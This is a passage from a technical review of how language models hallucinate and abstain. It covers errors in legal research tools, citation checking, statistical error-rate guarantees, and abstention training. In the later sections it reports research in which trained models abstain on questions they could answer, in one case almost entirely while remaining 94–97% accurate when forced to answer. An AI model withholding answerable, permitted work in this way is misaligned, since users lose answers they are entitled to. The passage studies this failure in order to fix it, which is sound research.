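| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| False or misleading | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Coverage | 82% | 75% | 38% |
| Risk | 21% | 44% | 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave false responses to the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions, so its answers were more than twice as likely to be false. It searched only articles by its provider's own lawyers, not court decisions or statutes, which probably explains its low coverage but did not make its answers more reliable.

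Per 100 questions, Westlaw's tool gave 22 more accurate responses than Ask Practical Law AI, but also 16 more false ones. It was therefore the better of the two unless a false response did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as an accurate one did good. At that level of harm, both tools were worse than no answer. Lexis+ AI was better than no answer until a false response did nearly four times as much harm as an accurate one did good.

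Answer length accounts for part of the difference in error rates. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a single false statement made a whole response count as false. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't represent ordinary legal work. The companies have changed their products since the test.

The errors came from different steps, with poor search contributing to 47% of Lexis+ AI's false responses. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, the tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. In a separate trial, it answered a request for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, with a real case by someone else.

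Other responses relied on law that no longer applied. Lexis+ AI presented the rule from one California case as valid even though it cited the later decision that had overturned it. Documents that had been overruled or came from the wrong jurisdiction contributed to 23% to 38% of false responses, depending on the tool. A collection of past decisions has to contain overruled cases, so removing every outdated document isn't an option.

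Sometimes the model had the right text available but didn't follow it. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's false responses. In one, the tool attributed the defendant's position to the court, which had only reported it. Ask Practical Law AI described the old constitutional test for abortion laws as current and cited three articles that all discussed its reversal. The model may have answered from memory and attached the articles, but outsiders can't see enough of the system to be sure.

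Westlaw's tool also stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that, after the model wrote an answer, the software removed citations to cases marked as bad law. If so, the safeguard left the bad rule in the answer and removed the easiest way for a reader to detect it.

### Citations with and without web search

A system that searches the open web isn't limited to a fixed collection of documents, and it can answer short factual questions very well. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly. They built a harder test from conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Outside programming, models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A program then checked whether each source existed and whether its full text supported the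 claim.

Web search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average rate of unsupported output across the four subjects from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. (For programming, the rate is the share of whole responses with an invented package or function.) The improvement was uneven, and on legal questions GPT-5.2's rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with search.

Results for the research questions show which errors search removed.

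| | Faulty reference | Content not supported by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

With search, Claude and GPT seldom invented a source, but they often attached details to a real source that didn't contain them. One reason is that they couldn't open the PDFs they found, so they may have cited papers after reading only a summary. Claude also cited more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers, which may explain part of the gap between them. An unsupported claim can still be true, and the checking program's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched human judgments only 88% of the time. The test also gives no coverage figure, so it can't show whether either model should have answered less. Both models have since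 been replaced by newer ones.

The same kind of error persists when a model has the right text and clear instructions. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tested models on questions with several parts, only some of which the supplied material covered. When told to stay within the material, models mostly stopped filling the gaps. The main remaining failure was to answer a covered part correctly and add a claim that the material didn't contain. A system that can only release or withhold whole answers must either let the added claim through or lose the correct part. Checking each claim separately would let it remove the added claim and keep the rest.

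Documents can nevertheless reduce errors without a large loss of output. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model looked for problems in 213 prescriptions, first from memory and then with information from the drugs' package inserts. From memory, it raised 101 warnings, of which reviewers judged 42 to be hallucinations, such as interactions not in the insert. With the inserts, it raised 94 warnings, including 10 hallucinations. The share of hallucinations fell from 42% to 11%, while the number of other warnings rose from 59 to 84, so the inserts improved the answers rather than just reducing their number. These counts don't show how many real problems the model missed. Eight of the ten remaining hallucinations concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions for more than two drugs, where the model had to combine several inserts.

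## Can a maximum error rate be guaranteed?

Retrieving documents reduces errors, but a developer can't tell from a system's design how many remain. To limit the error rate, the developer can grade the system's answers to a sample of questions, then choose a confidence threshold at which the error rate is very likely to be below a target. This works only if users' questions resemble the sample, and it can eliminate most of the coverage. Some theoretical methods don't require this resemblance, but they usually abstain even more.

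### How many right answers are enough?

Suppose a developer has already fixed a threshold and wants evidence that the risk is below 1%. The developer runs the system on new questions with known answers, ignores any it abstains on, and finds no errors among the rest. If the true risk were 1%, each released answer would have a 99% chance of being right, and n answers would all be right with probability 0.99^n. For n = 299 this is 0.0495, just under 5%. So after 299 released answers without an error, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%.

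The 95% describes the test rather than the particular system, and means that a system with a risk of 1% or more would pass at most 5% of the time. Many good systems would also fail. A system with a true risk of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of giving 299 answers without an error, so a developer will usually want a larger test that allows some errors.

| Errors found | Answers needed for a 10% limit | For a 5% limit | For a 1% limit |
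|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

Only released answers count. If the system answers 30% of questions, the developer needs about 1,000 graded questions to get 299 answers.

### Trying more than one threshold

Developers usually haven't chosen a threshold yet and want the most lenient one that passes. Each threshold that is too lenient has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck. If 20 such thresholds were tested independently, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. In practice the thresholds are tested on the same questions, so their results are correlated and the chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. A simple correction is to divide the allowed 5% by the number of thresholds tried.

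Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, keep that number small with a binary search:

1. The program sorts m graded examples by confidence and sets the threshold at the middle score.
2. It counts the examples that reach the threshold, n, and the errors among them, e.
3. It calculates a limit b, the risk at which e or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of exactly δ/k. Here δ is the chance of failure the developer accepts, and k is the number of thresholds the program will try.
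4. If b is below the target, the program moves to a more lenient threshold, halfway through the remaining lower scores. Otherwise it moves to a stricter one.
5. After k steps, where k is log₂ m rounded up, it returns the last threshold and its limit b.

When there are no errors, step 3 reduces to (1 − b)^n = δ/k, the same calculation as in the 299-answer example. With 1,000 graded examples, the search tries 10 thresholds, so each test may fail only 0.5% of the time. Certifying a 1% risk then requires 528 answers without an error. If the program tested all 1,000 possible thresholds with the same correction, it would need 986 error-free answers.

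Geifman and El-Yaniv tried this on image classifiers, allowing a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would fail. One classifier had an error rate of 6.5% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. With 5,000 graded images and a 1% target, the procedure found a threshold that gave 78.6% coverage and a risk of 0.92% on new images. On the graded images, the risk at that threshold was 0.79%, or about 31 errors in 3,900 answers, which left a safety margin of 0.21 percentage points below the target. On a harder set with 100 categories, coverage was only 21% with a 2% target.

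The search works best if risk falls steadily as the threshold rises, but risk does not always do so. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* that the search may therefore fail to find a threshold that meets the target. The limit b is still valid for the threshold the search returns, but b may be higher than the developer wanted.

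*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a search that needs no correction for testing several thresholds. The program tests a fixed list of thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient and stops at the first failure. It can certify a threshold with too high an error rate only if it wrongly passes the first such threshold on the list, and the probability of that mistake is no higher than the developer allows. The drawback is that if the strictest threshold lets through too few answers to pass its test, the search stops at once and certifies no threshold.

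No statistical method can make up for a weak model. Even if they ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, the small open models Kotte tested would have to abstain on at least 38% of TriviaQA and 78% of Natural Questions to meet a 10% error target. Of 716 combinations of model, test, score and target, Kotte could certify only 51 to 80 at strict targets, depending on the formula used for the error limit.

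### What conformal methods promise

*Conformal* methods also set a threshold from graded questions, but many of them give a different kind of guarantee. They assume that the graded questions and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Questions drawn at random from one large pool are exchangeable.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used such a method with Gemini Pro, a Google model. The model answered each question once, then ten more times with some randomness, and estimated how many of the ten agreed with the first answer. The program then chose the most lenient threshold at which (E + 1)/(n + 1) was no higher than the target, where E is the number of wrong answers released on n graded questions. Adding 1 to both E and n counts the next question as a wrong answer. With 99 graded questions and a 10% target, the threshold can let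 through at most nine wrong answers. With 15 questions and a 5% target, the system abstains on everything, because even with no wrong answers the formula gives 1/16, which is more than 5%.

This method limits the wrong-answer share (the fraction of all questions answered wrongly), not the risk (the fraction of given answers that are wrong). The proof needs a quantity that never rises as the threshold gets stricter, and the risk can rise. On TriviaQA, with a 10% target, the wrong-answer share was 7.1%, but the system answered only 35% of the questions, so about one in five of its answers was wrong. A user who heard that errors were "guaranteed below 10%" would probably expect fewer than one in ten answers to be wrong.

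With a simpler score, the number of agreeing answers, the system abstained on every TriviaQA question at this target, probably because the model gave the same wrong answer in all ten samples for too many questions.

The promise also holds only on average over all the sets of graded questions the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one set, and an unlucky one can produce a threshold that is too lenient. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee addresses this by limiting how often an unlucky set leads to a risk above b.

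*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) limits the share of errors among the answers released in a batch. For each new answer, the method counts the graded wrong answers that scored at least as high. It calls this count w and calculates (1 + w)/(n + 1), where n is now the number of questions used to set the threshold. A low value means that few wrong answers scored as high. In a batch of m answers, the method finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest value is at most αk/m, where α is the target share of errors, and releases the k answers with the lowest values.

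For example, with 500 answers and a 5% target, releasing 200 requires the 200th value to be at most 0.05 × 200/500, or 2%. If about 2% of graded questions produced errors with scores at least as high as the 200th answer's, the batch of 500 should contain about 10 such errors, which is 5% of the 200 released answers.

This guarantee is an average over batches, and a batch with no released answers counts as having no errors. A program could therefore meet a 5% target by releasing nothing for half the batches and answers with a 10% risk of error for the other half. The share of right answers the method can release also depends on the model. At a 5% target, Llama 2 13B could release about half of its right answers to TriviaQA questions, while OPT-13B, an older model that was wrong about half the time, could release almost none.

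In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) remove doubtful claims from a long reply instead of withholding all of it. GPT-4 writes a reply and splits it into claims. Their program counts how often each claim appears in five other replies to the same question, deletes claims that appear less often than a threshold, and merges the rest. It sets the threshold so that, on average, a chosen share of replies contain no false claims.

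A draft biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for instance, gave his date of birth and three nominations for a literary award. The filtered version removed these claims and kept those about his career at *The Globe and Mail*. Across a set of such biographies, the share of replies with no false claim rose from about 25% to 80%. A reply with every claim removed would also count as correct, so this measure, like the wrong-answer share, doesn't penalize leaving information out. With only about 25 graded replies per trial, the result varied between sets by a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

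More recent work again limits the risk itself. *COIN* (2025) applies upper limits similar to Geifman and El-Yaniv's to question answering. The method in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) controls the risk only as the number of graded questions grows without limit, but it gave 6 to 7 percentage points more coverage than a standard method with a guarantee for small samples. With a 15% target, it adds 0.85 for each wrong answer released and subtracts 0.15 for each right one, so it takes nearly six right answers to offset each wrong one. The total, plus a small margin, must not exceed zero at the chosen threshold or at any stricter one.

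*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) adds a separate guarantee about how often the model answers, so a system can't meet its target just by declining to answer. Its best method averaged 75% correct answers across six tests. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions against ranking the guarantees simply from weak to strong, because they limit different quantities.

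| Method and test | What stays below the target | How the guarantee holds | Target | Output kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv, CIFAR-10 images | Risk | With 99.9% probability | 1% | 79% of images |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, TriviaQA | Wrong-answer share | On average over graded sets | 10% | 35% of questions |
| Gui and colleagues, TriviaQA | Share of errors in a batch | On average over batches | 5% | Half of right answers, or about 40% of questions |
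| Mohri and Hashimoto, biographies | Share of replies with a false claim | On average over graded sets | 20% | About half of the claims |
| Lin and Dong, conversational questions | Risk | With unlimited graded questions | 15% | 46% of questions |
| Lin and Dong, medical multiple choice | Risk | With unlimited graded questions | 15% | 59% of questions |

All these limits apply to errors as the grader counts them. Gui and colleagues marked an answer right if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. On a set of questions about timetables, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the language model itself as the grader. They checked 100 cases by hand and found that the model had graded 4 wrongly. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one, so a 5% limit on the measured rate would allow a true rate of up to 10%.

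### When the questions change

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns against quoting a certified limit without stating its assumption that future questions are exchangeable with the graded ones. A small change in the questions can break a strict limit. Suppose a system with a 1% certificate has a true risk of 0.5% on familiar questions, but 20% of the answers it releases to unfamiliar questions are wrong. Its overall risk passes 1% once unfamiliar questions make up about 2.6% of the answers. The certificate does not detect this change. When Kotte moved thresholds between tests, 14 of 16 transfers missed the target.

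A developer who gets feedback can keep adjusting the threshold. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, describe a program that makes a weighted random choice among 1,000 possible thresholds for each question. If the system answers, the user marks the answer right or wrong, and the program lowers the weights of thresholds that do badly. The program can use one mark to judge many thresholds, because every threshold at or below the answer's score would also have let that answer through.

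The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each question after watching the program's earlier decisions. But it covers only the total over a long series of questions, and the program can make many errors while it adjusts. At 95% confidence, the published formula allows the risk to be as much as 7.5 percentage points above the target after 30,000 questions if the system answered all of them, and more if it often abstained.

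In practice the program did better than this. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a random mixture of 60,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with a 10% target. The risk was 7.0% when 20% of the questions came from Natural Questions, the harder set, and 13.8% when 80% did. Across the mixtures they tried, the risk was 5–7% on TriviaQA and 16–21% on Natural Questions, so users with hard questions faced a much higher risk than the overall figure. The feedback came from another language model, which agreed with human graders about 92% of the time. Real users may often be unable to tell whether an answer is right.

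### Can a system avoid errors altogether?

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied classifiers that are never wrong when they answer. They assumed that the correct rule belongs to a known set of rules and that the training examples contain no mistakes. The learner keeps every rule that fits all the examples and answers only when those rules agree. The correct rule is among them, so a unanimous answer must be right, wherever the question comes from.

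Suppose a courier charges extra above some weight but doesn't publish the limit. Past parcels of up to 8 kg went at the normal price, and those of 11 kg or more cost extra. A learner given these examples can be certain about a parcel of 5 kg or 20 kg, but has to abstain at 9 kg. More examples narrow the gap between 8 and 11 kg. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no learner with zero error can answer more often than one that abstains only within the gap.

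With a richer set of rules, coverage can be zero. Suppose the rule is a straight line that divides two kinds of points, and every point lies on a circle. If all the examples so far are of one kind, some line can still separate any new point from all of them, so the learner has to abstain on every new point, no matter how many examples it has. The problem is worse for general knowledge, because nobody can write down a manageable set of rules that is sure to include the correct one.

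In 2008 Li, Littman and Walsh proposed a related framework in *Knows What It Knows*. Questions can arrive in any order, and an opponent may choose them. Whenever the learner abstains, it finds out the right answer. The answers it gives must all be accurate, apart from a small allowed chance of failure in problems with noise, and the fewer times it abstains, the better it performs.

In one of their examples, a fight breaks out in a bar whenever a certain troublemaker is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. Each night, the learner sees who is in the bar and must either predict whether there will be a fight or abstain. With ten regulars, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. The learner abstains only when the remaining pairs lead to different predictions, and the outcome then rules out at least one pair, so it abstains on at most 89 nights.

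A learner that must avoid every error may have to abstain far more often than one that is allowed a single error. Suppose one of 1,000 codes opens a lock, and a learner has to predict whether each code will open it. Always predicting "no" produces only one mistake, but a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain 999 times if the right code comes last.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser, 2020) describes a learner that receives all the test questions in advance, without the answers. An opponent may have chosen these questions. The learner first trains a classifier in the ordinary way, then looks for another that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees on many test questions. It abstains on the questions where the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains.

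This limits both the share of wrong answers on the test and the share of ordinary questions, like those used in training, on which the learner abstains. With n training examples, n test questions and a set of rules of complexity d, both shares are at most about √(d/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Halving these limits therefore takes roughly four times as many examples. The learner may still abstain on all of the opponent's questions. Like El-Yaniv and Wiener's result, this result assumes that the set of rules contains the correct rule.

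### Facts that nothing else reveals

Those theories rely on a rule that examples can reveal, but many facts follow no such rule. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Kalai and Vempala derived a lower bound on a language model's errors about such facts.

The argument starts with an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed. In a large random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday statements in a model's training text are about people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the text doesn't contain.

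About 20% of the birthday statements made by a model that closely imitates its source must therefore be about birthdays it has never seen. Nearly all of these will be false, because the model can't tell true dates from false ones and each person has about 364 false dates for every true one. The error rate is thus at least the share of facts seen once, minus a term for how badly the model imitates its source and some small corrections. The number of facts seen once is used only to estimate how many facts are missing, so the errors need not be about the facts seen once.

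Kalai and Vempala call this close imitation "calibration", meaning roughly that the model produces each kind of statement as often as it occurs in the source. This is different from the calibration of confidence scores. The bound doesn't apply to a model that abstains, because abstaining breaks this condition. The model can reply "I don't know" where its source would have given a date, so 20% of its statements no longer have to be about unseen birthdays. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the extreme case of a system with a calculator and a fixed list of stored answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system need not invent anything, but its coverage is tiny. The theorem explains why a model trained only to imitate text makes errors, but it sets no minimum risk for a system that can abstain.

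Related results show that a system may have to give up some valid output to avoid producing anything invalid. In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan imagined a program that sees one valid example after another and has to produce new ones. They proved that, if the program has a list of possible languages that includes the right one, it can eventually produce only valid output. In *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024), Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that, for many lists of languages, a large class of programs can't do this with *breadth*, meaning that they can't also produce the full range of valid output. This class includes programs that write word by word, as language models do.

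For example, suppose the valid outputs are either all integers or all integers from some unknown minimum upward, and the lowest example so far is −5. A program that never goes below the lowest example will produce no invalid outputs, but if every integer is valid, it will always miss infinitely many. If it instead assumes that every integer is valid and the minimum is actually −5, it will produce invalid outputs. More valid examples can never rule out the possibility that every integer is valid.

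Breadth differs from coverage, since a system might answer every question it is asked and still be unable to produce some true statements. The theorem also depends on the program seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that if the program also gets examples of invalid output, it can achieve both validity and breadth for any list of languages. In the number example, a single correction, that −6 is invalid, would determine the minimum.

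## Should a model learn to abstain, or should its answers be filtered?

A developer can use graded answers to fit a filter outside the model, as in selective answering. *Abstention training* instead changes the model itself so that it writes "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. Models trained to abstain often have lower error rates than filtered models, but they usually answer a different share of the questions. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the two at the same coverage and found that most of the advantage of abstention training came from better answers. On average, a filter on a model trained only for accuracy did at least as well as the models trained to abstain.

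### Teaching by example

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) developed an early method for training a model to say when it is unsure. They ask the model every training question once and compare its answers with the correct ones. Each training example contains a question, its correct answer, and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure. The example ends with "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. A variant replaces the answer itself with an expression of uncertainty.

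The original version always writes an answer first, so a developer can still rank answers by the probability of "sure". In 10 of 12 tests, models trained this way had better average precision, which rewards placing right answers first, than ordinarily trained models. In the tests on unfamiliar subjects, they did better in four of six.

The labels used to train a model to abstain needn't depend on knowing the right answers. On six models, at about the same coverage, Asaria and colleagues detected no difference in risk between R-Tuning-style labels, which use correctness, and labels based only on word probability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the risk was 14.9% with the correctness labels and 16.4% with the word-probability labels. Training on word probability in effect teaches the model to abstain where a simple probability filter would reject its answer.

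One drawback of fixed labels is that they describe what the model knew before training. They can also teach it to abstain far too widely. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, labelling a question "I don't know" if the model had failed it in all 256 attempts. That version then abstained on 91% of school mathematics problems and solved 2%, compared with 83% before training.

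### Rewarding silence

TruthRL, Wei and colleagues' own method, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, and another model grades them: +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer. Training then makes replies that score above the average for that question more likely, and the others less likely.

TruthRL scores an abstention above a wrong answer, which gets −1, and below a right answer. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining scores above the group's average, so the reward encourages it. In a group of right answers and abstentions, it scores below average, so the reward discourages abstaining on questions the model can answer. If abstentions also scored −1, the model would learn nothing from a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions, because every reply would have the same score.

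The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with retrieved documents. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| "I don't know" labels | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| +1 if right, −1 otherwise | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

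TruthRL gave more correct answers than the untrained model, which filtering that model's answers could not have achieved. Training for accuracy alone produced even more correct answers. Wei and colleagues didn't filter the accuracy-trained model's answers, so we can't tell from these results how much of TruthRL's low risk came from learning when to abstain.

### Training the stated confidence

A third route is to train the model to answer every question and state an accurate confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). With a stated confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 points and a wrong one loses 0.64.

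If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². This is smallest when q = p, where the penalty is p(1 − p) and the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Some other penalties for poor calibration would reward a model more for a wrong answer than for one that might be right. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0.

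Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, after removing paragraphs needed to answer some of the questions. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a model trained only to answer correctly. They then tested both models on six other question sets.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
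|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy training, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy training, word probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy training, probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy training, separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Confidence training | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Word probability ranked answers slightly better on HotpotQA, but the trained confidence was clearly best on the other sets. The separate classifier was a second model of the same size, so it also took much more compute to run. With confidence training, the developer still sets the threshold for abstaining and can change it later.

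### Where does the lower risk come from?

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, without retrieved documents. They trained a separate model for each of the nine pairings and compared its risk with that of a filtered model at the same coverage. To explain the differences, they split the risk r into parts:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis

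- r₀ is the risk of the original model when it answers everything.
- c is the coverage at which they compare the systems.
- G_ans, or *answering ability*, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right ones it spoiled, divided by the number of questions answered.
- G_dis, or *distinguishing ability*, is the share of unanswered questions that the original model would have got wrong.

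Suppose the original model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 30 answers, 85% of which are wrong. This removes 25.5 errors on average, leaving 24.5 among 70 answers, a risk of 35%. The formula gives the same result: 0.5/0.7 − 0 − (0.3/0.7) × 0.85 = 0.35. G_ans is zero because a filter doesn't change any answers.

If training also raises answering ability by 5 percentage points, the 70 answers contain 3.5 fewer errors and the risk falls to 30%. Filtering alone would reach 30% only if G_dis rose from 85% to about 97%, and even a perfect filter would leave a risk of 28.6%.

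A one-point gain in distinguishing ability lowers the risk by 0.43 points at 70% coverage, 1 point at 50% and 4 points at 20%. Good filtering is therefore most valuable in a system that answers only a small share of questions.

Of the questions TruthRL abstained on in the experiments, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong, almost the same share as for a filter based on semantic entropy. But TruthRL improved answering ability in all nine pairings, by 5.1 points on average. With Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, for example, TruthRL and the filter were almost equally good at choosing what to withhold, but TruthRL's risk was 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for the filter.

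The formula scores each abstention by what the original model would have answered. If training taught the model a fact but it still abstained on the question, the abstention counts as a success because the original model would have been wrong. G_dis may therefore slightly overstate how well a trained model abstains, but this doesn't weaken the finding that the trained model's advantage came from its answers.

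### Training for accuracy, then filtering

If trained abstainers do better because they answer better, a developer could train a model only to answer well and then filter its answers. Zhang and colleagues tried this, scoring right answers +1 and everything else −1. They compared the result with R-Tuning, TruthRL and UCPO. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the last of these methods, which adjusts the reward for abstaining during training. Each row below averages the nine pairings at the trained abstainer's own coverage, and the TruthRL row uses its standard reward of 0 for abstaining.

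| Trained abstainer | Its risk | Original model with semantic entropy | Original model with a probe | Accuracy-trained model with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Filtering the original model's answers already worked better than R-Tuning and UCPO. TruthRL did better than those two methods, and Zhang and colleagues tested it with three different rewards for abstaining. Across the 27 comparisons with TruthRL, the accuracy-trained model with a probe had a mean risk 1.5 percentage points lower, and its risk was lower in 17 of them.

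That lead came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where filtering won all nine comparisons by an average of 5 points. On the other two models, filtering won 8 of 18 comparisons, and its mean risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The three versions of TruthRL had similar coverage, so the 27 comparisons are far from independent. The results are stronger evidence that filtering can match abstention training than that it is generally better.

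Accuracy training can also damage the confidence scores that a filter needs. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions at 15% coverage, training raised the error rate among answered questions from 19.8% to 36.9% when the filter used semantic entropy. When the filter used a probe that was refitted after training, the error rate fell from 28.2% to 23.8%.

### Why is coverage hard to control?

A developer can change a filter's threshold at any time, but a model trained to abstain has one operating point. In principle, the developer could train several versions with different rewards for abstaining. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention s, answering scores better on average than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + s)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 should produce thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, and very different coverage.

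Zhang and colleagues found that these rewards changed TruthRL's coverage by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine pairings. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for silence increased, the opposite of what the developer would want. In a finer test with Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered almost everything at a reward of −1, its coverage dropped sharply at −0.9, and further increases made little difference.

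Wei and colleagues had more success on CRAG, where the same three rewards gave abstention rates of 15%, 24% and 34%. Control is therefore not always lost. Their model was given retrieved documents, which may have made its replies to each question more varied.

The method of comparing replies may explain part of the problem. TruthRL subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score and divides by the standard deviation. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that this can erase the size of a penalty. Suppose a group has one wrong answer and four silences:

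| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Wrong answer after scaling | −2 | −2 |

A lone right answer would get +2. When the model rarely answers, it is therefore trained as if a right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, which teaches it to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 4.5 should have set that threshold at 82%. The same arithmetic could explain the abrupt change in Zhang and colleagues' test. When the reward for abstaining is −1, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer. At −0.9 it scores only slightly better, but in any group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation makes that small difference count as much as a large one.

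Che and colleagues also studied a more extreme failure, in which a model stops answering almost entirely. If the model answers a question with probability P, training changes its tendency to answer by an amount proportional to P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when P is 50%, but only about 0.001 when P is 0.1%, so a model that almost never answers learns very little from its rare right answers.

Developers often add a penalty for departing from the original model, which should pull the trained model back towards it. Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor as the reward's push, so both disappear together. Meanwhile the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, so training appears to be working.

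The collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, the decisions on different questions depend on shared parameters with a limited range, and the model tries abstaining during training. Hard questions can then make the model abstain on easy ones too.

The experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 500 questions that it could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. A model with 7 billion parameters also largely stopped answering, but started again after more than 6,000 steps.

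TruthRL may avoid this because its training questions are easier on average, especially with retrieved documents. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, TruthRL answered between 19% and 92% of the questions, depending mainly on the model and question set. Che and colleagues' theory of near-total abstention therefore doesn't fully explain why TruthRL's coverage barely changed with the reward.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

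Zeng and colleagues describe how a fixed reward for abstaining can push a model's abstention rate towards either 0% or 100%. If abstaining earns half as much as a right answer and wrong answers earn nothing, abstaining scores below the average for the group of replies whenever right answers outnumber wrong ones, so a strong model learns never to abstain. On hard questions, abstaining usually scores highest, so a weak model learns to always abstain. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B reached 100% abstention during training on mathematics when the reward for abstaining was 0.5 or more.

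UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other, then gives abstentions a bonus that depends on the other replies in the group. In the basic form of UCPO, an abstention in a group of eight with three right answers and four wrong ones gets a bonus of about 0.65 times what a right answer gets. If the group has six abstentions, one right answer and one wrong one, each abstention instead gets a penalty of about 0.34 times what the right answer gets.

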